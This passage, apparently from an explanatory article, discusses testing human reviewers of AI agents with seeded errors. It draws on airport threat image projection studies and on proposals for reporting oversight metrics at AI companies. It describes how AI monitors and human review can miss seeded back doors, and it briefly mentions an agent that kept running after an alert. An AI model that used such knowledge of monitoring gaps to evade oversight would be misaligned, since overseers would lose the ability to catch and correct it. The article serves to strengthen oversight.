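Here t is the adjusted limit of 13.5%, L the original limit of 5%, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. N is the number of requests that Ben judged, and h and s are the numbers of known harmful and known sound requests that the company used to estimate his error rates. The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence.

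With 10,000 judged requests, 100 known harmful ones and 1,000 known sound ones, the pass mark is 11.9%. An agent would be at that mark if about 2.7% of its requests were harmful, well below the 5% limit. With only 100 known sound requests, the pass mark drops to 8.8%. Ben rejects 10% of sound requests by mistake, so even an agent that made no harmful requests would usually fail. Having Ben judge more of the agent's requests would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of his false alarm rate.

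If the known requests are a random sample of the agent's work, the company can also count the harmful ones directly. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which the judge-based test is better than direct counting at recognising a safe system. With Ben's error rates, a 5% limit and a true harm rate of 2%, the condition is not met, so direct counting is the better choice. The judge-based test becomes the better choice with more accurate judges.

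In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the corrected test kept the risk of passing an unsafe model at about the intended 5%. But it assumes the human labels are correct, so any systematic mistake in them carries over into its results. Its approximations become less accurate when failures are very rare. The company would have to measure Ben's error rates again after each update to the agent, because retraining can raise his miss rate.

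### Test images in airport baggage screening

The idea of testing people with artificial targets during their normal work dates back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent referred to such suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors (quoted by Schwaninger and Wales in *One year later*). Airports have since adopted the idea as *threat image projection*. The X-ray system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the false item; otherwise, staff examine the bag further.

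In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 such tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many test images an airport needs to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Their measure is *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener.

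| Period | Images for 0.7 | Images for 0.8 | Images for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Last half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |

The numbers of images needed doubled because the average detection rate rose above 90%, and it takes more images to tell screeners apart when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. The average screener saw 345 images per half-year, and no screener saw 728 in the last half-year. A company can therefore use 29 seeded errors to put an upper limit on one reviewer's miss rate, but it needs many more to rank its reviewers.

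Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. The scores thus reflect real ability, but they overstate it, because screeners missed 21% of the items in covert tests, a higher share than they missed among the projected images.

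Live tests can also show when reviewers' performance drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster. An AI company could use seeded errors in the same way to decide when reviewers need a break, instead of assuming how quickly they tire.

Test results are useful only if someone collects them. In 2016, the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that incomplete and unreliable test data prevented the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) from fully evaluating its screeners. Some airports had not reported their results. GAO notes that the TSA issued new rules for collecting the data later that year.

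### Two proposals for AI oversight

Researchers have proposed similar tests for companies that develop advanced AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examine how these companies delegate their own research to AI agents. AI monitors check most of what the agents do, and less than 0.01% of it reaches a human safety reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues want the companies to report to the government how well this arrangement works, using three measures that bear on human review:

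- the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers;
- the time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to human review, and from the review to a remedy;
- the share of deliberately flawed proposals that managers reject when they make decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a model.

The first measure needs a more precise definition. Suppose a company seeds 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90, 30 of those reach human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 24. Pistillo and colleagues refer in one place to flaws that neither monitors nor people identify, which would give a figure of 10%, even though 76 flaws led to no human objection. Reviewers could dismiss every alert without making that figure worse. A company should report the result for each stage, because the reviewers in this example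 missed only 20% of the flaws they saw, and the other 70 flaws never reached them.

The second measure shows whether an accurate review comes too late. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. The measure can also warn of overload. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity per week, so an incident with 5,000 alerts would take them almost two years at that pace.

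Ghanem proposes indicators for whether a reviewer is in a position to review properly:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded faults the reviewer catches without help from AI |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Missing fields in the decision records |
| Independent judgement | Share of decisions in which reviewers recorded their own view before seeing the machine's; how often the two differed |
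| Vigilance | Share of seeded faults caught over time; override rate compared with the machine's error rate |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to stop the system | Time needed to stop it in drills |

Reviewers will find it harder to satisfy several indicators together with a formality than to satisfy any one of them that way. If Ben types "looks fine" before he opens the agent's summary, he technically meets the condition for independent judgement, but he will still miss seeded faults. Ghanem has not tested the indicators in an experiment.

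No AI company appears to have published such a miss rate for its own safety reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies have let outsiders test their AI monitors with seeded failures, but nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people behind the monitors. Anthropic states that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The closest published figure comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, not the staff who oversee the company's agents. Some figures on timing are public, such as Anthropic's statement that its reviews almost always take place within a week.

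### Objections to live testing

Seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones, as the covert tests at the airport suggest. One reason is that some artificial images look wrong, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners inspect 600 test images from a large European airport. Misaligned items appeared in about one image in six and were easier to detect. The researchers estimated that without them, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. Visible flaws therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference in detection between artificial and real threats.

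An AI company can make the test more realistic by seeding copies of errors the agent really made. To estimate how much the test overstates reviewers' accuracy, Ghanem suggests dividing the miss rate for the agent's own errors by the miss rate for seeded ones. If blind second reviews show that Ben misses 30% of the agent's own errors but only 10% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3, and the company should not rely on the lower figure. Even without this correction, seeded errors can show whether he is getting better or worse, provided their difficulty stays the same.

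Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the detection rate rose over four years, but they could not determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more once the average detection rate approaches 90%, starting with the easiest images. Ghanem advises companies to keep their test errors secret and change them regularly.

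As a side effect, immediate feedback may lead screeners to assume that a bag is safe once they know it contains no test image. Frequent covert tests counteract this because the system does not announce them.

Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more alert, even if they cannot recognise individual tests. The tests are partly meant to have this effect, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. But the measured miss rate then applies only while the company continues the tests. If it seeds errors for one month a year and announces the month, that month's miss rate is a poor estimate for the other eleven.

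A more serious danger is that a seeded error gets into use. Unlike a projected bomb, a seeded deletion request could destroy real records if both reviewers approve it. The company can give the gate a secret list of seeded requests never to carry out. As a second safeguard, the requests can refer only to dummy records, so nothing valuable is lost if the list fails. Seeded flaws in code need similar care, because other developers may build on a flawed change before anyone removes it. Ben may also mistake a real error for a test and not raise the alarm, so the system should tell him at once whether an error he finds was seeded.

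Finally, people may change how they work to improve their scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and the European Union requires additional training for those who fall below a threshold. A reviewer can meet a target for seeded errors by rejecting anything unusual. Buser and colleagues could not check for this because the system did not record false alarms separately. The database company should therefore include unusual but sound requests among its tests and measure how often reviewers miss errors and how often they reject sound requests. Override rates and review times are even worse targets, since Ben can reject a few sound requests at random or leave each list open for five minutes. They are more useful for deciding which reviews to examine more closely.

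Small samples also make personal consequences unfair. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% will miss at least 3 of 29 seeded errors about one time in six by chance.
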